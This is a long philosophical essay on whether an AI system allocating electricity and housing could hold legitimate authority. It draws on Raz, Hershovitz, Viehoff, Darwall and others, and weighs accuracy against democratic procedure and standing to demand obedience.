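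The argument depends on separating what people use power for, how they use it and who they are. Lazar calls the corresponding standards substantive justification, procedural legitimacy and proper authority. Procedural legitimacy requires, among other things, that those in power follow rules people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people contest decisions. Proper authority requires that they have a right to exercise that power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and denies that competence alone can provide it.

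The allocator's record is mainly evidence of what its power achieves. Ruth might receive the right limit from a company she had no part in choosing, and have no way to contest it. On Raz's test, these facts matter if they affect how well she would conform to her reasons, or if the decision is one people should make for themselves. Lazar thinks they matter even when the results are good, because people subject to power they have not authorised and cannot control do not stand as equals to those who hold it.

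Lazar also thinks that authorisation must be public. In one of his examples, a town has a computer choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, nobody can establish that he is entitled to give the order. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

### Adoption by an institution

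The city council could meet the view requirement by adopting the allocator's outputs as its own. In November 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written a law that the 35-member council had passed. He had entered a 49-word prompt and had not told his colleagues that he used ChatGPT. Rabanos and Spaić think that nobody intends the particular words of such a text. But the councillors voted to make the text law, as legislators do with drafts by human assistants, and that seems to be enough on Raz's account.

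The council couldn't vote on a million electricity limits every evening, so it would have to resolve in advance that whatever limits the allocator sets are the council's orders. It is doubtful whether each limit would then be the council's view. Raz raised a similar problem for Ronald Dworkin's theory, objecting that it allows for laws that express nobody's judgment about what people should do. Leiter Reports' *On Raz’s Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone’s View* considers whether the objection also applies to H. L. A. Hart, who thought that officials in some legal systems use moral principles as a test of valid law. Lisa Christensen Gee, a law student, had pointed out that these officials do have a view about how to decide which laws are valid. The post replies that they need not have a view about each law that passes the test. By the same reasoning, the council would have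 a view about how to set Ruth's limit, but not about whether it should be 35.

On Raz's wording, a directive need only be presented as someone's view, so the council can treat the software's limits as its own, as a minister does with regulations she has signed but not read. It does this if it publishes every limit in its own name, hears complaints and corrects mistakes, but not if it blames the software whenever Ruth complains.

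Adoption also changes the service argument, because Ruth would now be following the council. Suppose that on one evening in five, officials ignore the allocator and decide for themselves whether she may use her oven, and that they are right on 60% of those evenings, when the allocator would have been right on 90%. Over 100 evenings, the council's orders would be right on 72 of the 80 when officials follow the allocator and 12 of the 20 when they don't, for a total of 84. This is still better than Ruth's 70, but using the allocator's 90 would overstate the case for obeying the council.

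The council also cannot give the allocator's outputs authority that the council lacks. Better figures may strengthen its claim to be obeyed on the electricity supply, if it has authority there. But if it has no authority to decide who lives in Ruth's flat, its endorsement of an order to leave does not give Ruth a duty to obey.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that even an institution with legitimate powers may need a new justification when it automates them. By legitimate power they mean only power that is morally permissible to hold. They accept that an employer already entitled to screen job applicants may need no further justification to do it with software. But automation often gives power to new parties or changes the power of existing ones. COMPAS did both by giving its developer, Northpointe, influence over who stays in jail before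 trial and by letting judges rely on scores that were hard to examine. The company that decided how much Daniel's shortfall should count would have gained power as Northpointe did, even if the council's authority over the grid was secure.

Stone and Mittelstadt deny that accuracy, expertise or efficiency can justify such power. They also warn against relying on public acceptance, since people tend to stop questioning systems they use every day and to assume that software is objective. They think consent often fails too, because people cannot understand or avoid these systems. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation. On Lazar's account, a public vote could give the council the right to issue the allocator's limits, whereas on Raz's it could make up only a small shortfall in the service argument for obeying the council.

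## Decisions people should make themselves, alone or together

Even if the council backs an allocator and it has a long record of setting good limits, it might have no authority over some parts of Ruth's life. Raz's independence condition restricts authority to matters on which it is better for the subject to conform to reason than to decide for herself, unaided by the authority. Where it is more important that Ruth decide for herself, the allocator's ability to decide better is not enough to bind her.

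Raz's examples of such decisions are choosing a career and choosing friends. Hershovitz reports that Raz treated these choices as an exception to the normal justification thesis in *The Morality of Freedom*. When Raz revised the service conception in 2006, he listed independence as a separate condition. He admits that some people might conform better to their own reasons if the government chose their careers. For example, a school leaver may become an accountant when officials who had read her reports might have foreseen that she would flourish as a nurse. In Raz's view, the government would still have no authority to make her train as a nurse.

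Choosing can matter because some goods hardly exist without it. If the city assigned Ruth a friend and ordered her to see him on Tuesdays, he would not be much of a friend. The order would also fail the normal justification thesis, since it would not give her what she has reason to want. The nurse, by contrast, might be good at her job and come to love it, but the order would still have made a decision for her that shapes most of her life. The independence condition therefore counts against that order, even if the normal justification thesis does not. The government could still advise her to consider nursing.

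### From voltage to housing

Decisions about voltage easily meet the condition. Suppose the solar panels on Ruth's roof are raising the street's voltage to a level that may damage appliances, and the allocator orders her building to disconnect them for twenty minutes. Choosing the voltage at her sockets herself would not make Ruth's life any more her own. The voltage just needs to be right, so the allocator's authority here depends on its reliability and on Raz's other conditions.

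Her evening limit is a mixed case, and much depends on what the allocator orders. If it limits her to 35 units, she can still choose between cooking for her sister and charging her car. If it requires her to leave the oven off and charge the car, it makes that choice for her, even if she uses the same amount of power either way. An allocator that set only totals would leave people more of the choices that matter to them.

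Housing and work are closer to Raz's examples. Where Ruth lives affects whom she sees, what she can walk to and how she spends her days. Daniel wants to work as a carpenter, one of the few jobs left in the city, although the allocator predicts he would be happier teaching. Leila's band needs a room two evenings a week. In each case the allocator's prediction may be correct, but the person may still have good reason to want to decide for themselves.

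But scarcity complicates the comparison with friendship. If Ruth keeps her flat, the family of five can't live there, and they also have an interest in choosing their home. The value of choosing therefore supports both claims to the flat. It is a reason to let people decide how to use their shares, but it doesn't determine how large the shares should be.

The allocator can sometimes help people choose without choosing for them. Suppose Ruth wants Daniel's flat, Daniel wants Leila's, and Leila wants Ruth's. No swap between two of them would suit both, but if all three move at once, each gets their first choice. Among a million households, an allocator could find many such chains that nobody else would notice, and it could propose them without ordering anyone to move. This would not help the family of five, who have no flat to trade.

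The more broadly we read the independence condition, the less authority the allocator has. If the condition excluded every allocation that shapes how people live, the allocator would have authority over things like voltage and water pressure, but not over most of what people care about. If it excluded only direct orders about careers and friends, the allocator could still end Leila's musical career by never giving her band a room. A more plausible reading lies between these two. The allocator could have authority over how much each person gets, as long as the shares leave people a real choice of how to live, but seldom over what they use their shares for.

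That is still a considerable restriction, and it does not settle who should decide how large the shares are. Ruth cannot decide by herself how many rooms a person living alone may keep, since her answer would affect everyone who needs a home. But the residents could decide this together, and they might have reason to do so even if the allocator would choose a better rule.

### Hershovitz's argument from democracy

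In 2003 Hershovitz argued that Raz's theory cannot account for the importance of deciding together. The argument has five steps:

1. The normal justification thesis judges an authority only by the content of its directives.
2. The legitimacy of a political authority also depends on how it reaches its decisions.
3. So a government can pass Raz's test and still lack legitimacy, because its procedures are unacceptable.
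4. A government can also fail the test and still have legitimacy, because its procedures are good enough to make up for worse decisions.
5. The normal justification thesis is therefore neither the normal nor the most important test of political legitimacy.

The third step follows from the first two if acceptable procedures are necessary for legitimacy. The fourth depends on Hershovitz's stronger assumption that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right."

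Hershovitz does not think procedure matters everywhere. A patient doesn't care whether her doctor read the literature or consulted a colleague, as long as the treatment is the best available. A guitar student doesn't care whether her teacher learned from a theory of music education or from years of practice. In 2003 Hershovitz was willing to grant such experts authority based on their results, but by 2011 he doubted that good results were enough even for them. He thinks governments are different because people object to important decisions made behind closed doors, even when they are good.

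Hershovitz gives several reasons for caring about procedure, apart from the hope that open debate improves decisions. One is autonomy. Governments organise so much of people's lives that someone with no part in governing has less chance to organise her own. Another is respect for people as rational agents. Moral experts are harder to identify than medical ones, and if nobody is generally better placed than others to discover moral truth, nobody has a special claim to settle moral questions for everyone. He also cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that power, like wealth and education, is a resource that justice requires people to share fairly. Finally, people with no say may become resigned and even stop wanting what they think they cannot get.

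A better allocator could weaken the argument from respect most. That argument assumes that nobody is generally a better judge of moral questions than anyone else, and a system that was reliably better at them would make that false. Dahl's argument doesn't depend on this assumption. If the company that runs the allocator decides how many rooms people may keep, it has far more than its fair share of power, however wise its rule is. The effects on people's character could get worse as the allocator improved, since residents might see less reason to form opinions about how their city should work.

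The argument from autonomy has a different weakness. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, points out that under a binding vote, each citizen gains a tiny share of control over many other people's lives and loses much of the control over her own. In a city with a million voters, Ruth gets a millionth of the say over everyone's housing but has to accept the majority's rule about her own flat. If autonomy means shaping her own life by her own judgment, she loses more of it than she gains. She is still better off than she would be with no vote under an allocator whose rule binds her anyway, but that does not explain why the vote should bind her.

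### Respect for what the community has enacted

Hershovitz draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to explain how a law can bind people who think it mistaken. In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron describes "the circumstances of politics", in which members of a group need a common decision but disagree about what to decide. He argues that when they pass a law by a fair vote, it deserves respect whatever its merits. People should not immediately disparage it or look for ways around it, because for the time being it is what the community has decided.

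Suppose the residents vote that a person living alone may keep two rooms, and that Ruth voted for three. On Waldron's view, she may campaign for repeal, but she should not list an imaginary lodger to get around the rule. She owes the rule this respect because it came from a fair vote among people who disagreed. She would not owe it the same respect if the allocator had issued it, even if its effects were the same and two rooms was the better limit.

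Hershovitz agrees with Waldron, provided the procedure is fair, but finds it unclear how this respect differs from an obligation to obey. He also suggests that Raz asks the wrong question about democracies when he asks what can give some people the right to rule others, because in an ideal democracy people bind themselves. A football team can decide which tournament to enter, or a couple where to live, and the decision can bind the members even though nobody outside the group has ruled them. A political community might do the same, although he concedes that it is hard to say in what sense the people who lost the vote have bound themselves.

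Rule by an allocator is further from this ideal than rule by any human government. An official who sets a two-room limit will probably have to live under it. The allocator needs no rooms, so it is not in any sense among those bound by the limits it issues.

Viehoff accepts that democracy is valuable but argues that respect for people's judgment doesn't create a duty to obey democratic decisions. If Ruth values her neighbours' capacity for judgment, she has reason to protect their freedom to speak, develop their views and run their own lives, and perhaps to support giving everyone a vote. But none of this requires her to do whatever they decide, and if she thinks their decision is wrong, she can hardly obey it out of respect for its correctness. This is a serious gap in the appeal to respect, which may give people a reason to set up a democracy without giving them a reason to obey it.

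### Is taking part one of Ruth's reasons?

A defender of Raz can reply that the normal justification thesis already covers all this. If Ruth has reason to comply with the results of fair votes, she conforms better to her reasons by complying with those results, so fair votes pass the thesis's test.

Hershovitz answers that this makes the thesis empty, because it could absorb any rival theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true in the same way. If legitimacy came from royal blood, a defender could say that people have reason to obey those with royal blood and conform better to that reason by obeying them. He adds that Raz did not use the thesis like this. Raz could have said that nobody ever does better under an assigned career, because choosing her own career is one of the things she has reason to do, but he made careers an exception instead.

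Hershovitz also thinks the reply is wrong about what the test assesses. When a directive concerns prescription drugs, the test is whether people make better decisions about drugs by following it. Whether they make the decision in the way they ought to is a separate question that would need its own criterion.

The charge of emptiness succeeds against the reply as stated, because "Ruth has reason to comply with fair votes" is nearly the conclusion that the defender needs to prove. But a more careful version would begin from a reason that people could accept or reject without knowing which institutions have authority. Suppose Ruth has reason not to use advantages that her neighbours lack, such as knowing how to falsify the housing register, when they settle their common affairs. If keeping to the voted rule helps her conform to that reason, this counts in favour of the rule's authority. This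 claim is substantial because it could be false, for instance if there were no such reason, or if the vote itself favoured people with the same advantages.

The careful version also partly answers the second objection. Ruth's reason not to exploit an advantage over her neighbours bears on how she fills in the housing register, so the dependence thesis allows a directive about the register to be based on it. But she might conform to that reason equally well by obeying a directive from the allocator. So the careful version allows for some procedural values, but it doesn't explain why it matters that the residents made the rule.

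### Could the independence condition cover collective choice?

Raz could give a different reply, based on the independence condition. If it can be more important for Ruth to choose her friends herself than to choose them well, it might also be more important for the residents to set their housing rules together than to have the best rules. The allocator would then lack authority over housing even though it satisfied the normal justification thesis. Raz seems to leave room for this when he writes, in a passage that Hershovitz quotes, that how people decide what to do is sometimes "of independent value".

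This reply answers the charge of emptiness, at least in its original form. It treats procedure as a separate condition, so the normal justification thesis remains a test of results that a government can fail. But defenders might extend that condition to whatever procedures people turn out to care about, and then the theory as a whole would exclude nothing. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which decisions belong to the group and why. Housing rules, unlike voltage, would be a plausible candidate because they shape everyone's life and depend on contested values.

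The condition's wording is also a problem, because it compares conforming to reason with deciding *for oneself*, but Ruth does not decide for herself when a million people vote. The residents' assembly is another authority over her. Raz would need to add that people sometimes have a claim to decide as members of a group. That claim would need its own defence, since those who lose the vote get neither the outcome they wanted nor control over their own case.

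Even with that addition, the condition could only take authority away from an accurate allocator, which would explain the third step of Hershovitz's argument. An authority must meet both of Raz's conditions, so a vote whose results fail the normal justification thesis would still lack authority. The table shows the resulting position of each side.

| | Normal justification thesis alone | With an independence condition for collective choices | Hershovitz |
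|---|---|---|---|
| The allocator sets better housing rules than residents would follow on their own, and gives them no say | Supports its authority | No authority, if deciding together matters more | May lack legitimacy |
| A fair vote produces somewhat worse rules than residents would follow on their own | Does not support its authority | Still does not support its authority | May have legitimacy |
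| A fair vote keeps producing disastrous rules | Does not support its authority | Still does not support its authority | Probably lacks legitimacy |

The second row is less of a problem for Raz than it looks, because he holds that participation is valuable in itself and that its value may justify accepting "some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". Hershovitz acknowledges this and says he is probably willing to accept more shortfall than Raz is. That is a difference of degree, but Hershovitz also rejects Raz's view that democratic legitimacy comes mainly from the quality of the decisions.

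### Democracy judged by its results

Raz defends democracy mainly as a means to good decisions. In a passage quoted in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel 2012), he describes it as a system that gives people opportunities for informed participation, and whose purpose is to promote sound decisions. It "relies, for its legitimacy, on its ability to deliver sound decisions." He also notices a reason to doubt that it will. Someone may vote to abolish capital punishment because she thinks it wrong, but the system counts her vote only because she cast it, and would count a vote cast for a foolish reason in the same way.

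A majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose that 101 residents vote on a yes-or-no question, that their errors are independent, and that each is right 55% of the time. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 residents, it will be right about 99.9% of the time, more often than an allocator that is right 90% of the time. But if each resident is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 will be right about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate will be right even less often. Rondel doubts that voters are generally better than chance, citing David Estlund's point that people who share a prejudice can easily do worse than a coin flip. Even when voters are better than chance, adding more of them helps less if they share errors, just as consulting a second system helps Ruth less if it shares the first one's errors.

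Rondel quotes Raz as saying that legitimate authorities are more likely to lead to soundly reasoned action "than any alternative method of deciding what to do". The allocator is one such alternative. If it set better housing rules than voters did, democracy would lose the advantage that Raz's defence of it relies on, except to the extent that the value of participation made up for the worse rules.

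Rondel argues more generally that expertise and democracy conflict, because democracy includes everyone and counts each voice equally, while not everyone can be an expert and expertise gives some voices more weight. He concludes that Raz's theory has no room for the moral value of democratic procedures. This goes too far, given what Raz says about participation. But the theory does give procedure a secondary role, and a large enough difference in results could outweigh the value of procedure.

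### Equality without reliability

Viehoff defends a duty to obey democratic decisions that does not depend on their quality in this way. He begins with personal relationships. In a marriage between equals, neither spouse has much more power than the other over their common life. Suppose a couple want to lead a Christian life and one of them, a church deacon, knows far more about what that involves. They would come closer to their ideal if she made all the important decisions. But they still have reason to share them, because otherwise they would not be living together as equals. Viehoff calls this requirement nonsubjection and thinks it also applies to fellow citizens.

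The rest of the argument depends on two facts about politics: people disagree about what justice requires, and they often need common rules anyway. If they cannot agree, and may not use unequal power to get their way, they can settle on a rule only by treating the result of an egalitarian procedure as binding. Each must follow the result because the procedure produced it. If each followed it only when she thought it right, they would still have no common rule. So the result excludes some of their other reasons, as an order does on Raz's account, but on grounds of equality.

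The need for coordination would not be enough by itself. Viehoff imagines a tax code that an exemption for one person would slightly improve. If she simply takes the exemption, the scheme works just as well for everyone else, so the need for coordination gives her no reason to pay. Ruth might also be right that the two-room rule should have had an exception for people with her history, and one falsified entry in the register would not stop the housing system from working. On this account, she would still be wrong to falsify it, because she would be using a power her neighbours lack to settle a matter they should all settle as equals.

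This explains better than the appeal to respect why the vote binds her, because it identifies what she would do to her neighbours by disobeying. It also makes reliability largely irrelevant, because even if Ruth's judgment about housing is better than the majority's, she would not be settling the matter with her neighbours on equal terms if she acted on it.

The egalitarian argument has a gap, however, as an objection to the allocator. Viehoff allows that people can also preserve equality by tossing a coin or by submitting their dispute to an impartial outsider. The outsider may have far more power than they do, but since she is not a party to their relationship, this does not make them unequal to *each other*. An allocator that no resident controlled, and that treated all residents impartially, might be such an outsider. The argument would then support its authority over housing disputes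 because the allocator was impartial, so an impartial but less accurate system could serve the same purpose.

Whether the allocator is impartial would depend on who sets its goals. If the company can decide that an elderly resident's shortfall counts double, its managers, many of whom are probably residents too, have more control than anyone else over how the residents live together. If some people know how to word their requests so that the allocator favours them, they also have more control than others. The allocator's role as an outsider is also limited to settling disputes. If everyone in the city agreed that people living alone should have two rooms, there would be no dispute to settle, and an order to give them only one room would have no authority on this ground.

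Viehoff says people might still prefer democracy to a coin toss because it may produce better decisions and because there may be value in deliberating and voting. The first reason would favour a more accurate allocator. The second is close to Hershovitz's concern, but for Viehoff it is a reason to choose democracy, while the duty to obey comes from equality. So Viehoff's argument is very effective against rule by the most competent *citizens* but much less effective against rule by a competent outsider.

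### Whose moral expert?

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, offers a separate argument against epistocracy, Estlund's word for rule by those who know best, and this one does apply to outsiders. Political authorities have to tell people what to do all things considered, so they need moral expertise as well as technical skill. They also need authority over most members of the community, because a housing system or a tax system works only if most people follow the same rules. Most people must therefore have reason to obey the same expert, not just some expert or other. Viehoff calls this the convergence condition.

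People can often agree on who is an expert in a craft, since someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But to judge a moral expert's record, a person has to compare it with her own considered moral views. Suppose two systems propose housing rules, and one gives great weight to long attachment to a home while the other gives it almost none. Ruth reviews both and concludes that the first is wiser. Daniel, who thinks only total welfare matters, concludes that the second is. Each may have improved on their own first thoughts by consulting a system, but in different directions, so neither system has authority over both of them on these grounds.

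People could converge if they followed a system without asking whether it was an expert, as children obey their parents simply for being their parents. For example, residents might all obey whichever system the city had installed. But Viehoff thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting in politics. If the feature that leads people to obey a system, such as its having been installed by the city, is unrelated to the quality of its directives, they may be following bad directives.

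Convergence, like the problem of checking the allocator's record, is a smaller obstacle for electricity than for housing. Viehoff still allows expertise a place in government, since voters may consider it when they fill an office whose authority has some other basis. If a fair vote installed the second-best allocator, that system would have whatever authority the office had, and the more accurate system would have none.

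### Letting a machine work out what the public wants

An AI system might seem to avoid the conflict between accuracy and democracy by working out what the residents would decide. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines tools of this kind. Platforms such as Polis collect statements from participants and ask others to rate them. An algorithm then uses the ratings to look for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In some newer proposals, language models write the statements and predict how each person would rate them.

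Revel and Pénigaud argue that such tools should help people discover what they think, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. They hold that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning it does not exist independently of the procedures people use to find it. There are only more or less reasonable representations of it, and each depends on choices the designers make. They compare these representations to a compass, which helps travellers find their way without prescribing a route.

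An invented example shows how much the designers' choices can matter. Suppose 70% of residents are settled in their homes and 30% are waiting for one. Among the settled residents, 90% agree that nobody should have to leave a home after twenty years, compared with 20% of those waiting. In both groups, 60% agree that people who give up spare rooms should get first choice of smaller flats.

| Statement | Settled residents (70%) | Residents waiting (30%) | Whole city |
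|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should have to leave after twenty years | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| People who give up rooms choose first | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The system will report that the city wants to protect Ruth's home if it looks for the most popular statement, but that the city wants to encourage her to move if it looks for agreement across groups. It could give either answer even if it were perfectly accurate about every resident's opinion.

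But indeterminacy alone does not show that the output can't be binding. Elections have the same problem, since different voting rules can produce different winners from the same opinions, yet people commonly treat their results as binding. The more important difference is that voters *do* something in an election. Ruth can listen to the family of five, change her mind on the way to the polling station and take responsibility for her vote. Even if a model predicts her vote correctly, she has not taken part in a decision. A prediction would be a good substitute if voting served only to collect information about preferences, but on Hershovitz's view, and to some extent on Raz's, it has other purposes too.

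Revel and Pénigaud add that people's preferences depend on the setting in which someone asks for them, and that good tools would prompt people to reflect on their views in light of other people's. So before the city votes, the allocator could show settled residents what people waiting for homes have said, and point out a rule that both groups might accept.

### Whether the objection weakens as the gap grows

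Hershovitz concedes that people can tolerate only so much bad decision-making. A fair procedure that consistently produced disasters might undermine the autonomy and respect that made it worth having, and democracy may sometimes be "a luxury too expensive to afford". A sufficiently reliable allocator may therefore seem to defeat the objection.

But this concession is about how bad the results of the vote are, whereas the gap in reliability can grow just because the allocator improves. If the residents' rules are tolerable today, they will be equally tolerable after engineers install a better system. The voters' own reliability also limits what the allocator could add. If they choose the right rule on 80 questions out of 100, even a perfect allocator could correct only 20 mistakes, some of which may be minor.

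Still, better alternatives can change what people should be willing to tolerate. Suppose 200 residents die of cold each winter under the heating rules that the city voted for. This is a misfortune if nobody knows how to do better. But if the allocator's rules would reduce the number to 20, keeping the voted rules means 180 more deaths a year, and it is hard to believe that the value of deciding together could justify that. Viehoff also accepts that a procedure can lose its authority if its decisions are bad enough. He adds that people should assess a general rule of disobeying in such circumstances rather than each decision separately, because equality suffers if people obey only when they approve of the outcome. They should ask whether the rule would do enough good to make up for that.

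Whether a more reliable allocator comes closer to having authority over individual choices depends largely on how one reads the independence condition. On one reading, the condition compares the importance of conforming to reason on a matter with the importance of deciding for oneself, regardless of how much the allocator would improve the decision. A better allocator would then come no closer to having authority over Daniel's career. On another reading, the size of the improvement counts, so the case for letting him choose weakens as his own choices look worse compared with the allocator's. The second reading seems right when he is about to take a job that would kill him, but not when the allocator merely predicts that he would be a little happier teaching.

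People can also reduce the gap by taking advice. Suppose the voters would choose the right housing rule 75% of the time by themselves and 88% of the time after hearing the allocator's recommendations, while the allocator is right 90% of the time. Giving the allocator the decision would then improve accuracy by only 2 percentage points, not 15. Comparing the allocator with unadvised voters would exaggerate the accuracy lost by keeping the vote, unless the voters habitually ignored good advice. If they did, and people kept dying of cold, the vote might lose its authority over Ruth, but that failure alone would not give the allocator authority over her.

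## Darwall's objection: a good reason to follow is not a duty to obey

On many matters Ruth has little reason to insist on deciding for herself, and an accurate allocator might meet all of Raz's conditions on those matters. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that meeting them would show only that she has good reason to *treat* its orders as binding. For the orders to bind her, the allocator would need the standing to make demands of her and to hold her accountable if she ignored them.

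### What makes a demand valid

Suppose a man on a crowded tram is standing on a woman's foot. He has a reason to move because he is hurting her, and any passenger could point this out. But the woman can also demand that he move, because she has a right to have him keep off her foot. Darwall uses an example like this to explain second-personal reasons, which come from valid demands by someone we are answerable to.

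As Star and Delmas explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (2011), Darwall thinks four ideas form a circle: the authority to make a demand, a valid demand, being answerable to the person who makes it, and a second-personal reason to comply. Each implies the other three, and no fact from outside the circle can establish any of them. Facts about results and expertise lie outside it, so if Darwall is right, the allocator cannot acquire authority merely by being reliable.

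A review of Darwall's book *The Second Person Standpoint* gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private refuses, he makes a mistake and also, in some sense, wrongs the sergeant. A directed duty is a duty owed to a particular person, and breaking it wrongs that person.

In *From the Second Person*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall distinguishes two kinds of authority to demand that others do their duty. When one person owes another a directed duty, the person owed it has a special authority to demand that he perform it, to resent it if he doesn't, and to forgive him. Everyone else has only a representative authority, as a member of the moral community, to demand that people do what is right and to blame them when they don't. Darwall sees the same division in law. The people of California prosecuted O. J. Simpson for murder,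 while the estate of Nicole Brown Simpson and the parents of Ronald Goldman brought the civil case.

### The argument against Raz

Darwall's argument, set out over several papers, runs roughly as follows.

1. If one party has authority over another, the second has a duty to obey and is answerable to the first for disobeying.
2. The normal justification thesis asks whether a person would conform better to her reasons by treating someone's directives as replacing her own judgment.
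3. If she would, it is desirable for her to treat that party as an authority.
4. But it can be desirable to treat someone as an authority even though he has no standing to demand anything.
5. So meeting the thesis does not establish authority.

Raz accepts part of the first step. He agrees that exercising authority involves invoking a duty to obey, but denies that authority also involves a standing to hold people accountable. The fourth step needs the most support, and Darwall argues for it with examples.

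In a passage from *Authority and reasons* that McBride quotes, Darwall (2010) considers his own retirement. He has prudential reasons to save, apart from any duty to support himself or his family. He supposes that he would do best to follow a financial expert's directives, and that the value of making his own choices isn't great enough to change this. The example depends on his doing better by treating her as having practical authority than by taking her advice. With invented figures, he might retire with 400,000 dollars if he treated her instructions as orders, but with only 330,000 if he weighed them as advice, because he would overrule her whenever the markets fell.

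The thesis seems satisfied, yet the expert has no right to his obedience. If he ignores her and buys a boat, he may be foolish, but he hasn't wronged her. She could complain if he didn't pay her fee, but that complaint would rest on their contract.

Darwall's other example is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do better by treating the recording as an order. Darwall thinks the owner still has no duty to obey the clock, and would have no duty to obey a person hired to stand by the bed and give the same order.

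### Reasons of the wrong kind

Darwall says that the normal justification thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Suppose Ruth would sleep better if she believed that she had locked her front door. This gives her a reason to want the belief, but it is the wrong kind of reason for thinking the belief true, because it is no evidence that the door is locked.

Darwall takes the idea from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who applied it to blame. Punishing an innocent man might deter crime, but that would not make him guilty. Similarly, Darwall thinks the extra 70,000 dollars is a reason to act as if the expert had authority, but does not show that she has it.

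Star and Delmas object that this diagnosis will persuade only people who already share Darwall's outlook. Consequentialists, who judge actions or rules by their results, may think that duties and rights rest on benefits. Raz would also dispute the comparison with the door. Whether the door is locked doesn't depend on the benefits of believing it, but a speed limit seems to bind drivers largely *because* they do better when they treat it as binding. So the door example explains Darwall's objection but doesn't prove it. The retirement case is better evidence, because many people who accept that results can justify a speed limit will still doubt that the expert may order her client about.

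### Raz's reply

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but denied that she meets the normal justification thesis. At first only she knows which pension fund is best, but once she tells Darwall, he should believe her, and then he knows too. Following her directive would make him no more likely to choose the right fund than acting on his own new belief.

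McBride reconstructs the reply as two principles. First, an expert's instruction does not meet the thesis if, after she gives it, both parties know equally well what the subject should do. Second, she can have authority over him only if he can know that she knows better. Otherwise her word would not give him knowledge, and the gap in knowledge between them would remain. But if he can know this, each answer she gives closes the gap on that question, so she never acquires authority over investments in general.

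McBride does not explain why this argument does not apply to a traffic rule. The reason is probably that there is no correct side of the road for the legislator to know about before she chooses one. Drivers who hear the rule know where to drive only because she has made it and others will follow it. Raz limits his point to expert views that do not depend on the expert having given the instruction. In a passage quoted in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter 2019), he says that expertise is relevant to practical authority only when other considerations accompany it, such as a need for coordination.

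If the allocator tells Ruth that her fair share is 35 units, she can believe it and act on it, so she doesn't need an order to benefit from its accuracy. But this explanation works only when her problem is ignorance. People often know what to do and fail to do it. The man in bed already knows that he should get up, yet he might still do better by treating the recording as an order. The investor who sells in every panic may also know that he shouldn't. In both cases the thesis seems to be met without superior knowledge, so Raz would need another explanation of why the clock and the expert lack authority.

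Raz also thought that he and Darwall had different subjects. Star and Delmas report that he took Darwall to be concerned with who may demand that people perform their existing duties, whereas Raz was explaining the power to impose new ones. The difference is real, since the man on the tram had to keep off the woman's foot before she spoke, while nobody has a duty to file a tax return by a particular date until a government sets one. But the difference doesn't settle the dispute, because Darwall can ask why anyone is answerable to the government for missing the date.

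### Following as a means of doing one's duty

A defender of Raz can also deny that the thesis relies on the inference Darwall attacks, from "it would be good to treat these directives as binding" to "they are binding". On this reading, the reasons that the directives serve support obedience directly.

Viehoff sketches an argument that people have reason to take permissible means of meeting their moral requirements, and that following a more reliable party's directives can be such a means. If Ruth has promised to be at a meeting across town, the promise gives her a real reason to catch the bus, not just a useful pretence. Her duty to leave her neighbours their share of the electricity likewise gives her a real reason to keep to an accurate limit.

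This greatly weakens the comparison with the locked door. But a means is only as binding as the end it serves. Darwall's reason to save for retirement is prudential, so his reason to follow the expert is prudential too, and he still has no duty to obey her. Where the original reason is a duty, following the directive may be part of doing that duty. Darwall can accept this. According to Star and Delmas, he thinks the thesis looks plausible only where people are already answerable to one another, so it cannot explain where answerability comes from.

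Peter tries to explain how expertise could ground authority without turning all advice into orders, using David Enoch's distinction between pointing out a reason and triggering one. Someone who reminds a friend that it is his grandmother's birthday points out a reason to call that he already had. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing triggers the driver's standing reason to stop if anyone starts to cross. For Peter, the financial expert's advice resembles the birthday reminder, while a rule about which side of the road to use resembles the pedestrian's step. An expert's directive can have authority when it triggers a reason in this way.

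However, triggering a duty is different from commanding. Adams points out in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* that a pedestrian who steps into a crossing also imposes a duty on drivers to stop, but that a traffic officer imposes it by expressing an intention to bind them. A driver who fails to stop at the crossing wrongs the pedestrian, whose life he endangers. So Peter's distinction helps explain how a directive can change what people ought to do, but it leaves open whom they must answer to.

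### A thinner notion of authority

Star and Delmas defend Raz by questioning the verdicts Darwall expects about his examples. They describe a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. The coach orders him out of bed at seven, and they think the order binds him. If he stays in bed, others could criticise him as imprudent without blaming him morally. Star and Delmas see no good reason to limit practical authority to cases where moral blame is appropriate.

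Star and Delmas suspect that people resist this verdict because outsiders rarely know what would be best for another adult. If a cooking teacher knew exactly what was best for her student, and he had good grounds for believing that she did, they would call her a practical authority over him. They suggest that even the alarm clock might have such authority if it reliably helps its owner act on his reasons.

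Someone who sides with Darwall could reply that the coach has authority because the man hired him. A stranger who had secretly gathered accurate information about the man would have no authority to order him out of bed. Star and Delmas answer that the man has good grounds to trust the coach and none to trust the stranger. But suppose a public register proved that the stranger's instructions had improved thousands of lives. The man would then have good grounds to trust the stranger and would be unwise to ignore the instructions, but it is still hard to see why he would have to obey them. Ruth would be in the same position if an allocator had an excellent record but nobody had appointed it.

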